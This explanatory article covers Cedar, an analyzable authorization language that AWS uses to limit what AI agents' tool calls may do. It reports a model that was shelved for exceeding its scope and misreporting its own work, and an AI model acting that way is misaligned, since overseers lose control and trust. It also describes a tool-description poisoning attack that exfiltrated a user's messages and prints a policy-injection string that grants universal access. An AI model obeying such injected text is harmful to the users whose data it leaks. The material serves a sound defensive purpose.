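# Cedar and analyzable authorization policy languages for AI agent permissions

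## Background: permission policies, AI agents that use tools, and automated proof

Authorization is the process of deciding whether an identified party may carry out an action, such as a nurse changing a patient's record. It follows authentication, which establishes who the party is. An authorization policy language is used to write these permissions separately from the program that enforces them. Examples include XACML, Rego, and Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS designed Cedar to control people's access to applications, with policies that people could read and software could prove facts about. Since late 2025, AWS has also used Cedar to limit what AI agents may do. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out.

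### Access rules inside and outside the application

Programmers commonly write access rules directly into the application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate this with TinyTodo, a hypothetical program for shared to-do lists. Before returning a list, the function that fetches it uses four nested tests to check whether the requester is an administrator, the list's owner, one of its readers or one of its editors. It refuses only if all four fail. A programmer who drops a "not" or nests a condition wrongly can open the list to strangers or shut out its owner. Mistakes of this kind account for four of the top 25 software security weaknesses of 2023.

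Even correct rules are hard to audit and change when they are written into application code. An auditor has to read the program to confirm that a list's editors can do everything its readers can. Adding a new kind of user means editing the code in several places, each of which could introduce an error, and changing any permission requires changing the application.

The alternative, which Cutler and colleagues call policies as code, moves the rules into separate policies written in a language made for the purpose. An authorization engine, a program that evaluates the policies, returns allow or deny. In TinyTodo, one line replaces the four tests. It calls the engine and refuses the request if the result is deny, and it stays the same however the rules change. The component that intercepts an action, calls the engine and carries out the decision is the enforcement point, which in TinyTodo is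 that one line. Because enforcement is separate from the policies, even flawless policies don't protect a code path where the programmer forgot to call the engine, and this matters a good deal for agents.

Security engineers usually distinguish three models of access control, and TinyTodo uses all of them. Role-based access control grants permissions to groups of people. For example, any member of the admin team may do anything in the application. Attribute-based access control compares recorded facts about the requester, the resource or the circumstances. For example, a user may do anything to a list whose "owner" attribute names that user. A rule could also depend on the time of day or the network address.

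Relationship-based access control grants access based on links between the requester and the resource. For example, a user may read a list if they belong to its group of readers or editors. These links can have several steps. If Andrew adds the team of interns to his list's readers, then Aaron, an intern, can immediately read the list without any change to the policies. The models overlap, because ownership is both a relationship and an attribute, and Cedar represents a list's readers as an attribute whose value is a group.

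### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

Without tools, a large language model produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes such a model as suggesting a list of steps, which the user performs one by one. An agent performs the steps itself. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes agents as systems powered by language models that can interpret information, make decisions and act on their own. It summarizes *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published on May 1, 2026. That guidance lists privilege risks first among the dangers specific to agents.

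The model still does nothing but write. When it needs something from the outside world, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with named arguments, and the software around the model runs the function. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives an example whose core is this:

```
"name": "get_weather",
"arguments": { "location": "New York" }
```

The reply is text giving the temperature and sky conditions, and the software feeds this text back to the model. Requests to issue a refund, delete a file or make a bank transfer can all take the same form, with a different tool name and arguments.

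The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes this exchange. A server offers tools. The agent's side, called the client, requests the list and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it expects. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns the result. When the project behind the protocol released a new version on July 28, 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

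MCP carries tool calls but has no language for deciding which ones to allow. The specification requires servers to implement "proper access controls" and recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, but it leaves the method for both to implementers, who have often done little. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a security report that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2026, found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to create or delete. In one case from the report, users gave a server for the code-hosting site GitHub blanket access to act on their behalf, which allowed a malicious or compromised tool to read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

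The July version, which came after that report, tightened the checks on credentials and put the tool's name in a header of each web request. A gateway (a proxy between agents and their tools) can therefore allow or refuse a tool without reading the message. This is enough to enforce a rule such as "no refunds", but a rule about the size of a refund generally requires the gateway to read the arguments.

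### Why the limits sit outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state the limit in its instructions. David Richardson, an AWS vice president, gave VentureBeat the example of a customer service agent that may refund up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a human. Writing this rule into the agent's instructions would probably work most of the time.

It can fail without an attack, because the model's output is unpredictable and the model may misread the instruction or the case in front of it. An attacker can also make it fail through prompt injection, which means planting commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* attributes this weakness to the way models take in text: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's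 reply all arrive as tokens, and models do not reliably tell commands from data.

The NSA report recounts one such attack, in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server never touched WhatsApp, but the model read its tool's description along with every other tool's, and that text alone made the agent hand over the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and swapped it after its second use, so a user who checked it at the start would have found nothing wrong.

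Models are getting better at this, though not steadily. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, described Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

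Halving the number of flags is a real improvement for a developer who wants a helpful agent. It isn't enough for someone who has to guarantee that no refund exceeds $100, because a single exception breaks the guarantee and an attacker can keep trying until one turns up. An authorization engine always returns the same decision for the same request, and no wording in the prompt can change the policies it evaluates. The model can act only through the software that runs its tools, so that software, or a gateway behind it, can serve as the enforcement point.

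AWS considers other places to put the check and finds problems with each. A fixed workflow leaves the agent little room to adapt, which was the reason for using a model. When people have to approve every step, they tire and start clicking "yes" without reading. The NSA report adds that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without asking for consent again. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but they scatter the rules over many programs, which leaves the auditor with the same problem TinyTodo had at the start. AWS has a commercial interest in this ranking because it sells AgentCore, a gateway that works the way it recommends. However, its central argument, that a component an attacker can persuade should not be the one that enforces the limit, does not depend on the product.

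External enforcement covers only the calls that pass through the enforcement point, so an agent with another route to the same data can bypass it. It cannot distinguish a legitimate $90 refund from one that a fraudster talked the agent into giving. It also would not have addressed the other half of Jain's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was about how the model reported its own work to the user.

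### What a solver can prove about a policy

Moving the rules out of the model helps only if the rules are right, and a person reading twenty interacting policies can easily miss a gap. Automated proof can help find such gaps. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data and checks whether any values make it true. If some do, the solver can return them. To prove that an event can never happen, one describes it as a formula and uses the solver to show that no values make the formula true.

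Take a shop that must never refund more than $500, with amounts in whole dollars. The first line below holds for any refund, the second is the shop's policy, and the third describes the breach:

```
amount > 0
amount <= 100  or  tier = "gold"
amount > 500
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy all three lines and finds a gold customer and a refund of $501. This is a counterexample, a concrete request that the policy would allow. Suppose the author meant "and", so that only gold customers get refunds, and only up to $100. With that word changed, no values satisfy all three lines, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This result covers every amount and tier, whereas a test covers only the requests that somebody thought to try.

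The reliability of such an answer depends on both the solver and the translation from policy to formula. An analysis is sound if a reported proof is always right. A translation that lost the words about gold customers would be unsound, because the analysis would report that the first version of the policy was safe. An analysis is complete, in the sense used here, if a reported counterexample is always real. If the translation lost the line "amount > 0" and the shop asked whether a refund of less than one dollar could pass, the solver might return a refund of minus five dollars. No customer can make that request, so the policy's author would look for a fault that does not exist. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with an answer, though not necessarily quickly. Cutler and colleagues write that no authorization language before Cedar had a translation into SMT formulas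 with all three properties.

Providing these guarantees limits what a policy language can express. In a general programming language with unrestricted loops, no procedure can determine in every case whether a policy would ever allow a given request. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. A table of names and permitted actions is trivial to check, but it needs a separate row for every list to express the rule that owners may edit their own lists. Cutler and colleagues want a language to be expressive, fast, safe against authors' mistakes and open to exact analysis, and they concede that expressiveness makes the other three harder to achieve.

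Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. This matters little for a to-do list, but an agent that may not refund more than $100 could issue ten refunds of $90, and nothing in the tenth request would show that nine came before it. An agent is also more likely than a person clicking through an application to try a dozen routes to the same goal or obey a command hidden in a search result.

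In February, the US standards institute, NIST (2026), asked the public what new and unique problems agents bring compared with other software. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the institute intends to adapt existing identity and access standards, and policy enforcement could draw on attribute-based access control. One reason to build on existing standards is that a tool call closely resembles the requests Cedar already handles, in which someone asks to perform an action on a resource in a given context. It is an open question whether the two are similar enough for a language built to control people's access to applications to also suit limits on agents.

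## How Cedar states a permission and decides a request

Cedar began as a research project at AWS to create a language and an engine for Amazon Verified Permissions, a service that customers use to control access to their own applications. In The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents*, the AWS engineer Phil Estes recalls that the researchers wanted a policy system they could mathematically prove correct, and that they kept it separate so that others could plug it into their own programs. AWS released the engine as open source in 2023. Cedar's rules for combining policies predate it and match those of Identity and Access Management, the system that controls access to AWS's own cloud services. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes Cedar as building on more than a decade of experience with that system.

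On October 8, 2025, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a vendor-neutral home for open-source infrastructure software, accepted Cedar at its entry level, Sandbox. As of June 2026, the CNCF's page on Cedar showed no promotion. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* describes a plan to reach the two higher levels, Incubation and Graduated, and lists Cloudflare, MongoDB, StrongDM and Cloudinary among the adopters. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives three reasons NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents: software can always determine how two policies compare, the language is an open standard, and there is a path to supporting rules about sequences of events.

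### The parts of a policy

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent may refund up to $100 on an order, provided the order belongs to the customer it is serving. Nobody may refund an order whose payment is in dispute. In Cedar this takes two policies:

```
// Refund permit
permit (
  principal in Team::"support-agents",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
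) when {
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};

// Dispute rule
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  resource.disputed
};
```

A Cedar policy begins with its effect, either permit or forbid. The scope follows in round brackets and limits which principals, actions and resources the policy applies to. It allows only simple tests, such as whether an entity equals a named one or belongs to a named group. If the word "principal", "action" or "resource" stands alone, the scope sets no limit on it. In the dispute rule, "principal" stands alone, so the rule covers every principal, including human staff.

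The conditions are optional and come last, in curly brackets after "when" or "unless". They can compare attributes of the principal and the resource with one another or with the context, a record of facts about the request. Here the context holds the refund amount and the customer being served. The shop's software has to take that customer from the logged-in session, because an agent that could fill in the field itself could name any customer.

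This layout lets a reader quickly tell whether a policy depends on roles, attributes or both. According to AWS, the scope expresses rules about roles and the conditions express rules about attributes, so a policy with no conditions is purely role-based. The refund permit uses both.

Familiar syntax can still mislead. One Cloud Please's *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), an engineer's blog post on mistakes in writing policies, gives this condition, meant to let owners use a resource unless it is restricted:

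```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false &&
resource.isRestricted == false
```

Cedar attaches the second line to the "else" branch, so an owner gets access whether or not the resource is restricted. Brackets around the whole "if" expression fix this.

Some applications create policies while they run, for instance when a user shares a photo album. Cedar provides templates for this, which are policies with blanks for the principal and the resource. Pasting text together instead is dangerous. Cedar's security guide describes a program that inserts a user-supplied string into the scope of a permit that is meant only for principals above level 3. An attacker supplies this string:

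```
principal,action,resource); //
```

The bracket and semicolon end the policy early, and the two slashes turn the rest, including the level check, into a comment, so the policy now permits everyone to do everything.

### Entities, attributes and groups

Cedar represents principals, resources and actions as entities. Each has a type and an identifier, written together as in `Order::"1001"`. The entity store holds their attributes and group memberships. For the shop, part of it might look like this:

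```
Agent::"helper-7"
  parents:    Team::"support-agents"

Order::"1001"
  attributes: customer = Customer::"dana", disputed = false

Order::"1002"
  attributes: customer = Customer::"dana", disputed = true
```

An attribute can be a true-or-false value, a string, a 64-bit whole number, a set, a record or a reference to another entity. The "customer" attribute is a reference, so the refund permit can compare it with the customer in the context.

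Entities can have any number of parents, and those parents can have parents of their own. The only restriction is that the hierarchy must be acyclic, meaning no group can contain itself, even through other groups. With the `in` operator, `A in B` is true if A and B are the same entity or B is an ancestor of A. If the shop placed the team of support agents inside a larger team for all staff, helper-7 would also be in the staff team, and any policy about staff would then cover it.

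Actions can also form groups. A shop with separate tools for refunds, vouchers and credits could put all three in one action group and forbid them all with a single policy.

Cedar compares entities by type and identifier, so two orders with identical attributes but different identifiers are different entities. If an employee called John leaves and a new John receives the same identifier, the new John inherits any of the old John's policies that nobody removed. Both the security guide and One Cloud Please recommend using long random identifiers and never reusing them. This advice matters more for agents, because a company can create and delete hundreds of them.

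A policy can also allow the wrong request if it doesn't check the resource's type. One Cloud Please describes a ticket system whose policy lets people redeem any resource with the attribute "active" set to true. Alice's ticket is inactive, but her user account is active. If the application lets her choose the full name of the resource, she can submit her account as the ticket, and the engine allows it. At the time, Cedar had no direct test for an entity's type. Cedar's design records show that the developers had begun work on one, the `is` operator, the previous month, and they released it in December 2023. A condition such as `resource is Ticket` now prevents Alice's request from being allowed.

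The application has to supply the relevant entities with the request because the engine does not fetch any of this data. It isn't always obvious which entities are relevant. According to Cedar's guide to the problem, supplying every entity is always safe but can take too many resources for an application with a lot of data.

### Three refund requests

When helper-7 tries to refund $80 on Dana's order, the enforcement point sends the engine this request:

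```
principal: Agent::"helper-7"
action:    Action::"IssueRefund"
resource:  Order::"1001"
context:   { amount: 80, customer: Customer::"dana" }
```

The request satisfies the refund permit because the agent is in the right team, the action matches, 80 is no more than 100, and the order's customer is the one being served. It doesn't satisfy the dispute rule, because the order's "disputed" attribute is false. The table compares this request with two variations.

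| Request | Satisfies the refund permit? | Satisfies the dispute rule? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 on order 1001 | Yes | No | Allow |
| $250 on order 1001 | No | No | Deny |
| $80 on order 1002 | Yes | Yes | Deny |

The engine denies the $250 refund because no policy permits it, and Cedar denies requests by default. It also denies the refund on order 1002, although a policy permits it, because a satisfied forbid policy always overrides any permit.

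The shop can fix the refusal of the $250 refund by adding a permit, such as one that lets supervisors refund up to $500. No added permit can allow the request for order 1002. To help people tell such cases apart, the engine returns the identifiers of the policies that decided the request, which AWS's glossary for Verified Permissions calls determining policies. The list contains the dispute rule for order 1002 and is empty for the $250 refund.

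Because a forbid overrides any permit, different people can write policies for the same system without coordinating. AWS illustrates this with PhotoFlash, an imaginary photo-sharing site. Jane lets her friends see an album, and the site stores her choice as a permit. The site's operators have a forbid that blocks everyone except the owner from any photo tagged "private". If Jane mistakenly adds a photo of a receipt with that tag to the album, her friend Alice can't open it, even though Alice satisfies Jane's permit. A company could limit its agents in the same way, with the security team writing a few forbids and the team that runs each agent writing its permits.

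### The decision algorithm

Cutler and colleagues give the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which in plainer notation is:

```
decide(request, policies, entities):
    relevant  = slice(request, policies, entities)
    satisfied = those policies in relevant
                that evaluate to true
    if satisfied contains no forbid
       and at least one permit:
        return Allow
    otherwise:
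        return Deny
```

To evaluate a policy, the engine treats it as one long logical expression. It joins the tests in the scope and the conditions with "and", putting "true" where the scope sets no limit and reversing any "unless" condition. The dispute rule becomes:

```
true && action == Action::"IssueRefund" && true
     && resource.disputed
```

The engine evaluates the tests from left to right and stops once the result is known. If the agent is looking up an order rather than refunding it, the second test fails and the engine never reads the "disputed" attribute.

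The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. In the last step, the engine checks only whether the satisfied policies include a forbid and whether they include a permit, and evaluating one policy can't change the data that another uses. In a firewall where the first matching rule wins, by contrast, moving a line can open a port. Adding a permit in Cedar can turn some denials into approvals but never the reverse, and adding a forbid can only take access away. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the same decision rules for tool calls in AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents.

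### Finding the relevant policies

PhotoFlash stores a new policy each time someone shares an album, so it could easily hold millions, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given request. Policy slicing picks out the few that could matter. Cutler and colleagues file each policy under a two-part key, the principal and the resource named in its scope. If the scope doesn't name one of these, that part of the key is "Any". The refund permit's key is (support-agents, Any), and the dispute rule's is (Any, Any).

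When a request arrives, the engine lists the principal, all its ancestors and "Any", then does the same for the resource, and looks up every pairing. Helper-7 has one ancestor and order 1001 has none, which makes three entries times two:

```
(helper-7, order 1001)         (helper-7, Any)
(support-agents, order 1001)   (support-agents, Any)
(Any, order 1001)              (Any, Any)
```

A request needs (*p* + 2) × (*r* + 2) lookups when its principal has *p* ancestors and its resource has *r* ancestors. That number doesn't depend on how many policies the shop has, so the method works best when there are many policies and few layers of groups.

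Skipping the other policies is safe because a policy under any other key names a principal or resource unrelated to the request. Its scope would be false, so the request could not satisfy it. If slicing dropped a permit by mistake, the engine would wrongly refuse someone, but if it dropped a forbid, the engine could approve a request that the forbid should have blocked. Cutler and colleagues proved that their method never drops a policy that the request could satisfy.

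Policies with an open scope gain nothing from slicing. The engine retrieves the shop's dispute rule and PhotoFlash's rule about private photos for every request in their respective applications. The keys also ignore the action, so if a company has a hundred policies for one agent, each about a different tool, the engine will retrieve all hundred for every call. Cutler and colleagues mention that other schemes are possible, and one that included the action would suit such a company better. The company may not need one, since AWS says developers report typical decision times below a millisecond even with hundreds of policies.

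### What the language leaves out

AWS left general loops out of Cedar so that every evaluation finishes quickly. The number of steps usually grows in proportion to the size of the input, and at worst with its square, when a condition uses certain set operations. These limits don't protect an application that accepts policies from strangers, because a policy can still be enormous, so the security guide recommends limiting policy length.

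The drawback is that Cedar can't express some natural rules on its own. It can test whether a set contains an element, overlaps another set or includes all of it, but it can't go through a list of purchases and check that each cost less than $50. The shop's software would have to find the highest price first and supply it as an attribute.

Cedar policies also have no side effects. They can't change an attribute, write to a file or contact another computer. The engine can therefore evaluate many policies at once without one interfering with another, and it always reaches the same decision from the same request, policies and entity data. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that both auditing and automated reasoning rely on this. An auditor who has kept all three inputs can rerun an old request and see why the engine allowed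 it.

Cedar policies can't read from outside systems or write to them. A policy can't query the shop's database to find out whether an order is in dispute, so the application has to look this up and pass it in. If the application's data is an hour old, the decision is based on the order's status an hour ago.

Policy authors can't define functions either. In many programming languages a function can call itself, which can have the same effect as a loop. Without custom functions, the amount of computation each operation needs is known in advance, and a reader never has to look up a helper defined in another file. But authors have to repeat themselves. If five policies need the same test, each must spell it out, and any correction must be made in all five. Cedar's developers can add new types to the engine, and have done so for IP addresses and decimal numbers.

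AWS's *Limitations*, part of the AgentCore documentation, lists two smaller omissions that also affect how people write policies. Cedar has no floating-point numbers and no regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text. An amount such as $79.99 has to be written as a decimal, with at most four digits after the point, or as a whole number of cents. For text, Cedar has the operator "like", in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. It can check that an email address ends in the company's domain, but not that an order number consists of exactly eight digits.

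### When a policy produces an error

Suppose the shop imports some orders from an older system that never recorded disputes. One of them, Dana's order 1003, has no "disputed" attribute. Helper-7 requests an $80 refund on it. The refund permit evaluates to true as before. The dispute rule tries to read the missing attribute, which causes an error, and Cedar skips policies that produce errors. That leaves one satisfied permit and no satisfied forbid, so Cedar allows the refund.

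If the customer disputed that payment with the bank last week, the shop pays out on an order it meant to protect. The engine still returns Allow and reports the dispute rule's failure in the accompanying diagnostics, so an enforcement point that reads only the decision will miss it.

Cedar deliberately skips a forbid policy that causes an error. Its source code (version 4.11.0) includes a test that starts with a policy permitting everything, adds a forbid that uses a missing field, and checks that the answer remains Allow. The answer becomes Deny only when the test adds a forbid with no conditions. Skip is the only error-handling mode in the code. According to a comment there, the developers debated other modes, but their arguments aren't recorded in it.

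Cutler and colleagues do explain why a closely related error occurs when a policy reads an attribute of an entity that isn't in the store. The engine has no clear value to return. They considered a special "null" value but rejected it as a repeat of the "billion dollar mistake", a well-known name for the harm null values have done in other programming languages.

There is also a reasonable case for skipping a policy that produces an error. According to the security guide, evaluating one policy can't affect the evaluation of another, which matters when many people write policies for the same application. If any error forced a denial, one misspelled attribute in a policy with an open scope could lock out every user. Skipping limits the error's effect to the policy that contains it. For a permit, skipping is also the cautious choice, since an ignored permit grants nothing.

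Even then the result can hurt. One Cloud Please gives the example of a login policy that admits people from the company's main site, or an emergency account from anywhere, in which the author has misspelled the emergency attribute:

```
context.isPrimarySite == true ||
principal.isBreakGlasEntity == true
```

When people log in from the main site, the first test succeeds, so the engine never reaches the typo. The error appears only when someone tries to use the emergency account, and the engine then denies the request.

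Skipping a forbid policy removes a protection when the data is in doubt. One Cloud Please calls this one of the easiest ways to get an unexpected result from Cedar. Its example rule forbids connections to an administrative server unless the field "viaAdminNetwork" is true. The application leaves the field out when a call comes from any other network, so the rule causes an error and Cedar skips it for the calls it was written to stop.

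One remedy is to declare the data in a schema and run the validator, which flags any policy that uses an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. The "has" operator makes this check, but its placement can change the decision. The table shows three ways to write the dispute rule's condition and how each affects the decision on an $80 refund that the refund permit covers.

| Condition on the forbid | Disputed | Not disputed | Attribute missing |
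|---|---|---|---|
| `when { resource.disputed }` | Deny | Allow | Allow, with an error |
| `when { resource has disputed && resource.disputed }` | Deny | Allow | Allow, no error |
| `unless { resource has disputed && !resource.disputed }` | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The second version passes validation but still allows the refund on order 1003. It is slightly worse than the original because the validator no longer gives a warning. Only the third version refuses a refund unless the shop's records show that the order is free of disputes. Someone who adds "has" only to stop the warning can easily end up with the second version.

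The shop could instead declare "disputed" as a required attribute, and the validator would then accept the original rule. However, according to Cedar's language guide, the engine uses the schema to check policies when someone creates or changes them, not when it decides a request. The guarantee against errors holds only if the entity data matches the schema, and order 1003 does not match it. The application therefore has to check the imported orders before it passes them to Cedar.

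One Cloud Please also suggests having the application override the engine by treating Allow as Deny whenever the diagnostics contain an error. This brings back the risk that one faulty policy blocks legitimate requests. For a shop's refund agent, that risk seems worth taking, because a refused refund can go to a human within minutes, while money paid out by mistake is hard to recover. A hospital might reasonably choose the opposite for its records system. A compromise is to override only when the failed policy is a forbid, which the application can work out from the identifiers in the diagnostics.

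None of these checks on errors would catch a missing group membership. Suppose the shop forbids refunds by anyone in a "suspended" team, and the application fails to send helper-7's membership of that team. The test `principal in Team::"suspended"` is then false, so the forbid doesn't apply, and the diagnostics are empty because no error occurred. Cutler and colleagues deliberately made such comparisons return false instead of raising an error, to reduce the amount of data an application must supply.

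## How questions about Cedar policies are answered by proof

Cedar's tools can catch many policy mistakes before the engine decides any requests. The validator compares each policy with a schema and finds errors such as misspelled attributes. The symbolic compiler turns policies into formulas so that an SMT solver can answer questions about all possible requests, such as whether any refund could exceed $100. The compiler can translate only policies whose types are correct, so it relies on the validator.

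### Checking a policy against a schema

A schema declares the types of entity an application has, their attributes, which types can belong to which groups, and what a request for each action looks like. The online shop could use this one:

```
entity Team in [Team];
entity Agent, Employee in [Team];
entity Customer;
entity Order {
  customer: Customer,
  disputed?: Bool
};
action IssueRefund appliesTo {
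  principal: [Agent, Employee],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long, customer: Customer }
};
action EmailCustomer appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent, Employee],
  resource: [Customer]
};
```

The first two lines let AI agents, human employees and smaller teams belong to teams. The question mark makes "disputed" optional, since the shop imported some orders from a system that never recorded disputes. `Long` is Cedar's name for a 64-bit whole number.

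The validator checks a policy once for every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows. Cutler and colleagues call each combination a request environment. This schema has four, because agents and employees can each refund an order or email a customer.

The dispute rule in its original form, written as one expression, ends with the test `resource.disputed`. When the validator checks it for an agent emailing a customer, it puts the actual action in place of the word "action":

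```
true && Action::"EmailCustomer" == Action::"IssueRefund"
     && true && resource.disputed
```

The resource is a customer, and customers have no "disputed" attribute. A simple type checker would falsely report an error. The two actions differ, so the engine would stop at the comparison and never read the attribute.

Cedar's validator avoids the false alarm by using singleton types, which are types with only one possible value. Besides the ordinary type *Bool*, which covers both true and false, it has the type *True* for expressions that are certain to be true and *False* for those certain to be false. An expression that tests whether two different actions are equal has the type *False*. When that test comes first in an "and" expression, the whole expression must be false, so the validator gives it the type *False* and ignores the rest.

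Singleton types also help the validator find policies that have no effect. Suppose someone writing the refund permit puts `resource in Team::"support-agents"` instead of `principal in Team::"support-agents"`. Under this schema, orders and customers cannot belong to teams, so the policy has the type *False* in all four environments, and the validator flags it.

Checking a policy separately for each environment takes longer than checking it once, but Cutler and colleagues accept this to avoid false alarms. They recommend giving each action a single resource type. The time then grows roughly with the size of the policies multiplied by the number of actions.

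For refunds, the comparison of actions succeeds, so the validator goes on to `resource.disputed` and rejects it, because the attribute is optional and nothing in the rule establishes that it is present. It accepts the safer version of the condition from the previous section, which blocks a refund unless the order's record shows that there is no dispute:

```
unless { resource has disputed && !resource.disputed }
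```

To tell these apart, the validator tracks capabilities, which are the optional attributes certain to be present at a given point in the expression. If `resource has disputed` is true, the order has the attribute. The right side of an "and" runs only when the left side is true, so the validator allows `resource.disputed` there. The right side of an "or" runs only when the left side is false, so `resource has disputed || resource.disputed` fails validation. After an "if" where either branch could run, the validator keeps only the capabilities that hold in both cases.

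### The errors that validation leaves

Cedar's developers proved a theorem about the validator in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and found several bugs while doing so. According to Cedar's Lean documentation, the theorem applies when the schema is well formed, the policies pass validation, and the request and entity data match the schema. Under these conditions, every policy evaluates to true or false, or fails with one of three kinds of error that depend on data available only at run time.

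One kind of error comes from a missing entity. If the application sends a request about order 1001 but leaves that order out of the entity store, any policy that reads one of the order's attributes fails. According to Cedar's validation guide, the optional tools for checking requests and entity data against a schema do not confirm that every entity exists.

The validator can help the application decide which entities to send. It can limit policies to a given level, which is the maximum number of steps they may take from the entities in the request. Reading `resource.customer` takes one step, and reading an attribute of that customer takes two. Another theorem in the Lean documentation shows that if policies pass at level *n*, the engine gives the same response whether it receives all the entities or only those within *n* steps.

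Arithmetic overflow is another possible error. Suppose the shop records how much it has already refunded on each order, in a required attribute, and caps the total with this policy:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount + resource.refunded > 500
};
```

The largest value of a `Long` is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. If the shop has already refunded $1 on an order and an agent requests that amount, the sum is too large for a `Long`. Cedar raises an error instead of wrapping around to a negative number, as many languages would. Because Cedar skips policies that produce errors, the forbid doesn't apply. The refund permit's own $100 limit would still stop this request, but a permit that relied on the forbid to limit the amount would allow it.

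The remaining kind of error comes from special types such as IP addresses and decimal numbers, which Cedar builds from text. For example, a policy that builds an IP address from an attribute containing "XYZ" would fail. In its default strict mode, the validator prevents this by requiring the text to appear in the policy itself, where the validator can check its format.

Cedar's guide describes a schema as a contract between the application and its policies. If the shop changes the schema, for example by making a required attribute optional, policies that passed before may no longer be valid, so the shop should validate them again.

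### Turning policies into formulas

A policy can pass validation and still grant the wrong permissions. The validator would accept a refund limit of $10,000 where $100 was intended, since both are whole numbers. The symbolic compiler translates a policy into a formula that an SMT solver can use to check what the policy allows. Like the validator, the compiler handles one request environment at a time, which in this example is an agent refunding an order.

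The compiler first matches each Cedar type to a type the solver supports:

| Cedar type | Solver type |
|---|---|
| True or false | Boolean |
| Whole number | 64-bit bit-vector |
| String | String |
| Set | Set |
| Entity | Datatype containing the identifier |
| Record | Datatype with a field for each attribute |

A bit-vector is a row of binary digits. With 64 digits, the solver's arithmetic matches the engine's, including where sums overflow. A datatype is a structure with named fields. The field for an optional attribute contains either `some(v)`, where *v* is the value, or `none`.

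Next, the compiler declares everything it doesn't know about the request and the entity store. In simplified notation, the unknowns for a refund are:

```
principal  : Agent
resource   : Order
context    : { amount: 64-bit number, customer: Customer }

orderAttrs : Order -> { customer: Customer,
                        disputed: optional Boolean }
agentTeams : Agent -> set of Teams
teamTeams  : Team  -> set of Teams
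```

The top three are uninterpreted constants, which the solver may give any value of the right type. The other three are uninterpreted functions, so the solver may choose, for example, any assignment of teams to agents. A choice for all six describes one request and one entity store. Together, the possible choices cover every request and store that the schema allows.

The compiler then translates each expression into a term, which is a piece of a formula. Because an expression can fail, its term also comes out as either `some(v)` or `none`, with `none` standing for an error. The first line of each pair below is Cedar, and the second is a simplified version of the term:

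```
principal in Team::"support-agents"
some( "support-agents" is in agentTeams(principal) )

context.amount <= 100
some( context.amount <= 100 )

resource.disputed
orderAttrs(resource).disputed
```

The last term doesn't need an added `some` because the field for an optional attribute already has this form. If an order lacks the attribute, the term is `none`, which corresponds to the error the engine would produce.

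To combine the policies, the compiler uses the same rule as the engine. A request satisfies a policy only if the policy's term equals `some(true)`. For the shop's two policies, the formula for an allowed request is:

```
allow =  (refund permit = some(true))
         and not (dispute rule = some(true))
```

A forbid policy that fails with an error has the term `none`, which isn't equal to `some(true)`, so the formula treats it as unsatisfied. The analysis therefore reproduces Cedar's behavior of skipping policies with errors, even when this lets a request through.

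### Keeping the group hierarchy free of cycles

The solver's freedom to choose any function for group membership causes a problem. Nothing in the formula so far enforces Cedar's ban on cycles of groups. Cutler and colleagues show what goes wrong with this expression:

```
Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"
```

An expression that requires two different entities, A and B, to be inside each other can never be true in a valid entity store. However, the solver can choose a function that puts A inside B and B inside A, and report that the expression can be true. This false alarm would make the analysis incomplete.

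The obvious remedy is to add the rules for group membership to the formula. If *anc*(*t*) is the set of all groups that contain team *t*, directly or through other groups, the rules are:

```
for every t:         t is not in anc(t)

for every t and u:   if u is in anc(t),
                     then anc(u) is a subset of anc(t)
```

The top rule forbids cycles. The bottom one makes membership carry over from each group to the groups that contain it.

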